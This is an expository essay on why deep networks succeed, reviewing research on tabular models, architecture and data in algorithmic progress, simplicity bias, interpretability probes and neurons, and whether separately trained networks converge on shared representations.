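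On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. But a wider comparison, *TabArena* (2025), found that boosted trees were still competitive, that deep networks matched them when given more time and combined in ensembles, and that pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on smaller tables. TabPFN-2.5 raised the intended limit to 50,000 rows in November 2025. In February 2026, a group that included Varoquaux released TabICLv2, another transformer pretrained on artificial tables. Without any tuning, it beat a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 on the *TabArena* datasets, and it could process tables with a million rows. Boosted trees are still attractive when a user needs predictions that take little computation on ordinary hardware.

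Deep networks can therefore win on tables too, but the history does not fit premise 2 well. The networks that lost in 2022 also learned their features. The later ones have a different architecture and were first trained on millions of examples to learn what tables tend to be like. People designed the program that generated those examples, and so decided which kinds of pattern the networks would learn from them.

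## Other explanations: architecture, scale and a bias towards simple functions

Whether something explains deep learning's success depends on what we compare deep networks with. Feature learning cannot explain why newer networks beat decision trees on small tables where older networks lost, since both the newer and older networks learn their features. It could still explain why both can do things that a method with designed features cannot, which is the comparison in premise 2.

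Researchers who ask why deep learning works are often making other comparisons. Some compare a large network with a small one, or a transformer with a recurrent network trained on the same text. Others ask why training finds a solution that works on new data, when a network with millions of weights can fit its training data in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) separate two questions that people often confuse: why such a flexible model generalises at all, and how to improve one that already does. They point out that the first question applies to every highly flexible model, including kernels.

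### Architecture at equal compute

Convolutional networks and vision transformers do the same tasks with different built-in assumptions, so comparing them is a good test of how much architecture matters for images. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading transformers on several benchmarks. This challenged the view, held by many researchers at the time, that transformers were more accurate and made better use of very large image collections.

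In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained a series of convolutional networks on a very large collection of labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's specialised chips. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. The best network's top-ranked label was correct for 90.4% of images.

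One reason may be that transformers can learn properties that designers built into convolutional networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites evidence that trained vision transformers can treat shifted copies of a pattern more consistently than convolutional networks do. Convolution guarantees this consistency in theory, but real convolutional networks lose some of it when they shrink the image between layers.

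Architecture seems to matter much more for language. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017. They wanted to account for an earlier estimate that training a language model to the same performance took only one 22,000th as much computation in 2023 as in 2012.

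They trained both kinds of network at several sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach a given loss. For an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer. For a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Suppose the loss, minus the part that no model can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the training computation. If the exponent α is larger for the transformer (α_T) than for the LSTM (α_L), the factor by which the transformer saves computation grows in proportion to

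C^(1 − α_L/α_T)

With made-up exponents of 0.09 and 0.06, this is C^(1/3), so a thousand times more computation makes the saving ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured trends to about 10²² arithmetic operations, typical of large training runs in 2023. They estimate that at this scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing computation between more weights and more data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted by 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiplying, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total.

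This is a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is over a million times the smallest budget used to fit the trends. Researchers have also tuned large transformers far more than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the first two changes together still accounted for most of the gain.

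Even the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with steadily growing budgets. These models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

LSTMs also learn their features, so the 72% measures the advantage of one feature-learning method over another and isn't evidence for or against the claim that learned features beat designed ones. It does show that representation learning alone leaves much of language models' success unexplained.

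### How much of the progress came from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han varied the training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. For each year between 2019 and 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations of recipe and text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text ranges from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion words and word fragments from pages linked on Reddit, to a much larger collection filtered partly with a trained classifier.

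They compared models trained on different text by testing them on ten fairly easy sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the most computation they used, the newer text improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation would have, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent.

These results can be reconciled with Gundlach's because the starting points differ. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the most important change. The refinements to transformers after 2017 had only a modest effect in Gundlach's experiments, less than a factor of ten in total. The evidence fits a history in which the switch to transformers mattered a great deal and better data then improved results more than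 later adjustments to the network.

Patel and Han warn against applying their ratio to the largest models. Careful data selection may help small models more because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also argue that work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures such as gradients that grow out of control. A measure of efficiency at a small, fixed budget doesn't capture this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data and a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale. It adds that some estimates could be wrong by close to a factor of ten. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the progress, but reports signs that new architectures and training algorithms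 have begun to matter more.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known argument for scale in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The cost of computation keeps falling, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, in which case the way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge. Within a few years much more computation is available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the specialised one.

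Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. It outperformed approaches that tried to capture how people understand the game, which dismayed many of the researchers who had worked on them. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that scale helps only methods that can use it. A linear classifier on SIFT features has a fixed number of weights, so once it has enough photographs to estimate them well, another million will hardly change its predictions. A kernel method becomes more flexible as examples are added, but an exact version must compare every pair of them, which means about 845 billion comparisons for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Its built-in ranking of patterns also stays the same however many examples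 it is given. In the experiments by Göring and colleagues, the feature learning gap opened only as the training set grew, so the network made better use of the extra examples than its own kernel did.

The reply is right about much of vision and language but too strong as a general rule. The 1997 chess program judged positions largely by criteria that people had designed, and it used search to turn computation into better play. Learning features is also not enough to make good use of scale. The LSTM learned features but still gained less than the transformer from each increase in computation. Sutton's argument is compatible with premise 2 if feature learning is one of several ways to use computation.

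Scale also has benefits that don't depend on feature learning. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Statisticians have traditionally warned against such large models because they can fit accidental details of the training examples. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, rises near the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

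Wilson reproduces double descent using a linear model with fixed features. Beyond the critical size, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The usual method picks the setting with the smallest weights, which spreads the signal over many features and avoids large weights on a few unreliable ones. Adding features allows the weights to be smaller still. He notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989.

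### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made it hard to avoid asking why a network that could fit almost anything learns something useful. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained standard image networks with the same settings they had used with the true labels. The networks fit the random labels perfectly, but they were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

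When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks' error rate on new photographs rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased. With the true labels, the networks generalised well even without standard precautions against overfitting, such as dropout, though slightly less well than with them.

These results were a problem for the standard theory of generalisation, which offers a guarantee for learners that can represent only a limited range of functions. A learner that can draw only straight lines will usually fail to fit random labels, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. A network that can also fit random labels gets no such guarantee. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that the experiment also rules out an obvious defence of the theory, that gradient descent can reach only a small,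 simple subset of the functions the network could represent. If that were true, gradient descent should have failed on the random labels.

The architecture, the number of weights, the training algorithm and the capacity to learn features were the same whether the labels were true or random. So none of them can explain good generalisation without reference to the data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even pretraining on random labels sometimes helped later training on new photographs, because the network had still learned about the images themselves. In other conditions this pretraining did harm, because the network's later layers had become too specialised.

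### A built-in preference for simple functions

Mingard and colleagues think the missing part of the explanation is a bias towards simple functions, which networks have before any training. They studied functions that take seven bits and output one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes a function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured how simple a function is by how much its string could be compressed. For example, "output the first bit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if the inputs are in numerical order, and this compresses to a very short description.

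They then gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The chance of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K.

A learner needs an exponential preference for simple functions because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows in proportion to 2^K, so there are about a million times as many with complexity 30 as with complexity 10. A learner that chose at random would almost always pick a complex one. If the chance of learning a given function halves with every extra unit of complexity, the learner is equally likely to end up with a function of complexity 10 or 30. If it halves only with every second unit, complexity 30 is still about a thousand times more likely.

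Most networks have this preference whatever their starting weights, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Mingard and colleagues found a way to weaken it, by using a particular non-linear function (tanh) and making the random starting weights eight times larger. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64:

- **Normal preference.** The network generalised well when the target function was simple. It typically found a function even simpler than the target.
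- **Weakened preference.** The network fit the training inputs just as perfectly but made many more errors on the rest. It typically found a function more complex than the target.
- **No preference.** A learner that chose at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training inputs did no better than guessing.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that, even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average one, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. Both networks did badly on very complex targets, so a preference for simplicity only helps when the data have a simple pattern.

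Larger starting weights can also change training in other ways, such as by making it lazier. But Mingard and colleagues accurately predicted the results of training from how often random weights produce each kind of function and how well such functions fit the data. This is good evidence that the preference itself was responsible, at least for functions this small. It doesn't show whether changing features during training improves on the preference, which would be part of their second question.

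A bias towards simple functions doesn't explain why real data should be simple in the right way. According to SciTechDaily, the success of deep networks in science implies that their bias reflects something deep about the natural world. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this infers the world's simplicity from the very success that simplicity was meant to explain. They add that simplicity depends on how we describe a function. If we listed the 128 inputs in a scrambled order, the outputs of "output the first bit" would form a string that looks random. They think part of the explanation may lie in how people collect and organise data, and that it may differ from field to field.

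### What is special about neural networks

Wilson agrees that a preference for simplicity explains why flexible models generalise, but he denies that this is peculiar to deep learning. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰. It can fit 100 random points perfectly, so it could in principle memorise noise. During fitting, he adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x:

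penalty = γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + … , with γ greater than 1

The polynomial uses only its first terms when the points lie on a line, and so predicts new points well, but it can also fit noise by using its higher terms. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because it discourages complicated solutions without ruling them out. He also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a close relative of kernel methods. Like a deep network, the Gaussian process fits every label, and its predictions on new photographs get gradually worse as the share of random labels rises.

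Unlike Sterkenburg and colleagues, Wilson thinks existing theory already covers these cases. He relies on a theorem about how far a trained model can be compressed. If the model makes an error or not on each example, then with 95% probability

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(0.69 × bits + 3) / (2 × number of examples)]

where "bits" is roughly the model's size after compression by a method chosen in advance. Suppose a network fits 50,000 photographs perfectly and compresses to 8,000 bits. Its error on new photographs is then at most about 24%. If it has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories, it will usually need at least 166,000 bits, and the limit comes out above 100%, so the theorem promises nothing. For one real network with millions of weights, researchers have used this approach to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

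Sterkenburg and colleagues accept such theorems but say they leave the main question open. The guarantee is useful only if the trained network is compressible, which depends on the structure of the data. Both positions seem right. The theorem guarantees that a particular compressed network will generalise, but it does not explain why training on real photographs produces networks that compress so well. It also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover the out-of-distribution inputs that premise 5 is about.

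Wilson then turns to what does distinguish neural networks, starting with representation learning, which he calls "largely what sets neural networks apart from other model classes". For example, a network that predicts the angle at which a face is turned can learn similar representations for different faces at the same angle, even if their pixels have little in common. It can then estimate an angle of 60° after training only on angles far from 60°, which a method that compares pixels cannot do well.

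He names two other distinctive properties. The first is that the same kind of network works on very different data. A language model trained on text can even make competitive forecasts of numerical series with no further training. The second is that separately trained networks are usually connected by a path of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero, although the networks along the path make different predictions on new inputs.

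Wilson does not claim that only neural networks can learn representations, since some kernel methods learn their similarity formula. His argument supports premise 2 as a comparison with fixed features, though it rests on examples and does not measure how much of the advantage comes from learned representations. It gives the premise no support as an answer to the other questions people ask about deep learning's success:

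| Explanation | Question it answers | Does it distinguish deep networks from fixed-feature methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | Why do deep networks beat fixed features on many images, recordings and texts? | Yes, when the task needs features that nobody supplied and there are enough examples to learn them |
| Architecture | Why does one network get more from the same data and computation than another? | Partly: a kernel derived from a suitable architecture shares some of the benefit |
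| Scale | Why does a larger network with more training beat a smaller one? | Partly: linear models with fixed features can also improve with size, but networks can use extra data to improve their features |
| Training data | Why does the same network do better after training on one collection than on another? | No: better examples can help either kind of method |
| Preference for simple functions | Why does a network that could memorise noise generalise at all? | No: kernels and suitably penalised polynomials have one too |

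## What networks represent, and whether separately trained networks agree

A preference for simple functions narrows the range of solutions that training is likely to reach. If it narrowed that range to a single representation, premise 4 would be false, because the data would determine what a network learns even though no designer had chosen it. To test the premise, researchers have to compare the representations of separately trained networks, and to do that they first need a way to tell what any one network represents.

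### Reading a property and changing it

Saying that a network represents a property can mean that a probe can read the property from the network's internal values, that the network uses the property to produce its output, or that an internal pattern stands for the property in the world. A successful probe shows that the property can be read, but not that the network uses it.

Suppose the finished two-pixel network had an extra hidden unit, C, with weights of 1 on both pixels and an output weight of 0. C's value would be the image's total brightness, so a linear probe could read brightness perfectly, but C would have no effect on the output. An intervention, which means changing an internal value while the network runs, shows this. On the all-dark image, raising C from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, while raising A from 0 to 1 changes the output to 1.

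Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers combined probes with interventions. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on millions of computer-generated games, written as lists of moves such as D3 and C5. It learned to predict legal next moves almost without error, although it had never received the rules or a picture of the board.

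The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white. A small non-linear probe got about 2% of the squares wrong, while linear probes got about 20% wrong. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked well when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. A probe can therefore fail even though the network represents the property, because researchers looked for it in a different form.

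Next, Li and colleagues changed the internal values until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network carry on from there. Its predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Judged against that board, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. The method also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. This is good evidence that the network used the board state to make its predictions. (When the aim is to change a model's behaviour, researchers call this kind of intervention steering.)

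A network can use a board state and still compute it in an untidy way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites later analyses in which Othello-GPT appeared to update the board with a large collection of narrow rules. One rule assigned B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent only if someone had just played A4 and there were discs on B4 and C4. This fits Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello networks. Language models seem to do some arithmetic in a similar way. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 makes about 92.

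### What a representation stands for

Philosophers have long debated what makes an internal state stand for something in the world. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply that debate to machine learning. They accept that engineers can usefully call any internal encoding a representation, but object when researchers go on to infer that networks represent the structure of reality.

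They start from what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog. The dog causes the pattern, but so does the light reflected from the dog, and in the dark a horse might too. If the pattern represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and a person who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake.

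Teleosemantics, one family of answers, ties content to function. On this view, the pattern represents dogs because evolution shaped it to help an animal respond to dogs. Networks did not evolve, so Landau and Keren turn to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and design can also supply the function. For Shea, an internal state can represent something once it reliably guides successful behaviour in a system with a history of success and failure. What the state represents also depends on how later parts of the system use it. Finding out what a network represents therefore requires tracing its mechanisms and testing them on tasks, and a resemblance between two networks' internal values is not enough.

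Othello-GPT meets this standard fairly well. Training favoured predictions of legal moves, and the model uses its representation of the board to make them. When an intervention made that representation wrong, the model made the errors you would expect from a mistaken board. Some ambiguity remains, because the training data doesn't distinguish a board of discs from any other object that allows the same lists of moves.

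Premises 4 to 6 use "representation" only in the engineers' sense, so they don't depend on a theory of content. But Fodor's problem has a practical version. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, a feature that helps identify dogs might respond to the animal, to the grass or to the combination. All three fit the training data equally well, and the difference would show only on a photograph of, say, a dog on sand.

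### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who studied the insides of networks found that many units, or neurons, responded to several apparently unrelated things, though they had at first hoped to find one concept per neuron. They call such neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a famous example from an image network, a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

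One proposed explanation is superposition. A network can fit more features into a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of neuron values. For example, two neurons can encode five concepts if their directions are spaced 72° apart on a plane with one axis for each neuron. To detect a concept, a later unit measures how far the current values extend in that concept's direction. When only "dog" is present, the unit for "dog" gets 1, the units for the two neighbouring directions get 0.31 (the cosine of 72°), and the other two get −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each value and setting negative results to zero leaves only "dog".

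The scheme can fail when concepts occur together. Suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart". If a dog and a heart are both present, their own units each get 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold. The unit for "apple" gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which is above it, so the network registers an apple that isn't there. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Interference is much weaker in a layer with thousands of neurons, because it has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

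A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It takes a layer's values x, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and uses them to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the original:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature values above zero, so that only a few features are active for any given input. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of which people could recognise. One of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, seemed to represent God.

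The results on larger models disappointed many researchers. Astral Codex Ten reports that features that seemed well defined turned out to be vague, that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with the same data, varying only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. A list of features obtained this way therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the model, which makes it harder to tell whether two models have the same features.

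### The dispute over readable neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition explains much less than the field had assumed. He co-wrote the 2020 article that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its value the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

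Cammarata thinks that other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model came to respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the essay at length, includes another example. A neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. This looked like an arbitrary mixture at first, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

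His figures for language models are preliminary. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, can take positive or negative values, and each direction counts as a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning.

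The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi warns, so they don't show that the share of neurons people understand has risen from one to the other. They come from different models, and the 2023 project used an automatic test in which a language model wrote an explanation of a neuron and a simulation then predicted the neuron's values from it. The newer GPT-2 figure depends much more on what counts as one main meaning than on sample size, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

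Nanda objects to this. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

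Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come. He suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, allows that he may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision says that the famous neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count that as one meaning or two.

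A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's values on inputs that nobody used to work out its meaning, including ones that activate it only weakly. It is easy to find a theme that connects a handful of examples after the fact. The V-shape explanation correctly implies that the neuron should not respond to the dobermann or the snail's shell, which makes them more convincing evidence than the cats and cars.

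Premise 4 could still be true even if most neurons prove readable, because being able to read a feature after training does not show that the data or the designer fixed it beforehand. Readable neurons would be better evidence against premises 5 and 6, since engineers could inspect them before using the model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Premise 4 would be harder to defend if separately trained networks ended up with the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

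Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, so general-purpose networks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks. And if several representations would work, a shared bias towards simple functions should lead different networks to the same one.

Their main evidence was the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the share of an item's closest neighbours on which two networks' representations agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, set out how it works. The researchers take n images with captions, run the images through a vision network and run the captions through a language model. For each item i, they list the k other items whose images have the most similar representations, N_A(i), and the k other items whose captions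 do, N_B(i). The item's score is

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

which is the number of items on both lists divided by k. The overall score is the average over all items.

Koepke and colleagues compared the vision network DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using ten neighbours, and got a score of 0.135. This means the two networks' lists of ten nearest neighbours had 10 × 0.135 = 1.35 items in common on average. Two random lists would share about 0.1, so the agreement is clearly more than chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues' highest scores were around 0.16, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak alignment. They relied more on the trend that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision networks.

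### Neighbours among millions of items

A collection of 1,024 items may be too small to reveal disagreements. If it contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks, even if the networks would group a larger set of cars differently. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision network, but a caption that names the same model of car for the language model. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 items and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

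| Collection searched | Score with ten neighbours | Average number shared out of ten | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

In the larger collection, the two networks share only about one neighbour for every 12 items, though this is about 12,000 times what chance would give. Identical representations would share all ten neighbours of every item, whatever the size of the collection.

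Networks trained on the same kind of data agreed much better, with pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Agreement between vision and language networks also held steady as the collection grew, provided the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the total. They agreed about as well on the nearest 150,000 of 15 million items as on the nearest ten of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

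They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items and found that the trend with capability had weakened. Among the recent models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more closely with DINOv2. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by tests closer to plain text prediction.

Short captions leave out most of what an image shows, which could explain the gap. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

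They also compared how networks rank pairs of photographs by similarity. Over all pairs, the agreement between vision and language networks was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks. For pairs within the same category, the figure was 77–85%. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the two kinds of network differ mainly in how they arrange items within a category.

### Correcting for chance

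*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that scores on another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can be misleadingly high. CKA compares the similarities among all items in one network with the similarities among the same items in another, so it measures global agreement rather than agreement about near neighbours. When networks have thousands of internal values per layer and the test has only 1,024 items, even unrelated representations can score well above zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

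Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions at random, recompute the highest score, and repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. If s is the score with the correct pairs, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, with a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, and any raw score of 0.30 or less becomes 0.

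Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed better about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation.

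Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is already about 1% of the collection. They think the agreement that remained after calibration is the same broad agreement about categories that they found.

### Later replies

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Suppose each network represents an item as a sum of directions, one for each of the item's attributes, such as "animal" or "striped". If two networks represent the same attributes but give them different weights, items that share many attributes will be close together in both, but the exact distances will differ. In support, Bangachev and colleagues report that features from sparse autoencoders often agree better across models than the original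 representations do. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more closely on common words than on rare ones. This weaker agreement where training examples are scarce matters for Premise 5, which is about unfamiliar inputs.

Other researchers disagree about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures global agreement without requiring distances to match. For each model, the method builds a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the smallest possible total length of links. It then counts how many links two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally increased with model capability. The paper concludes that models' representations converge on which items are related, globally as well as locally.

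Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score.

Shi and colleagues also question the earlier criticisms. They show that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. They attribute the collapse among 15 million items at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a huge collection than in a small one. Koepke and colleagues describe the same effect, so the two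 groups differ mainly over what it implies about convergence.

Representations may converge further in science, where different models describe the same molecules. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On inputs similar to the training data, the better models had closely matching representations, even when one took text strings as input and another took the positions of atoms. On structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. Close agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they can handle unfamiliar inputs.

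These results limit premise 4 but don't refute it. Networks trained on the same kind of data share roughly four to six of an item's ten nearest neighbours, even among millions of items, so the data determine much of what a network learns. But the remaining differences could still affect behaviour, and networks that agree perfectly on familiar items could still disagree on new ones. The two solutions to the two-pixel task that illustrated premise 4 encode all four training images identically, so any similarity score computed on those images would be perfect, yet the two solutions respond differently to a half-grey pixel.

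### One picture from two networks

Similarity scores also reveal little about how a network builds its representation. Kumar and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's two coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. Recording one hidden unit's value at every pixel gives another picture, which shows everything that unit does.

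One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. The visitor chose some favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them to make the next set. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

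In the bred network's hidden units, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to parts such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's hidden units form irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

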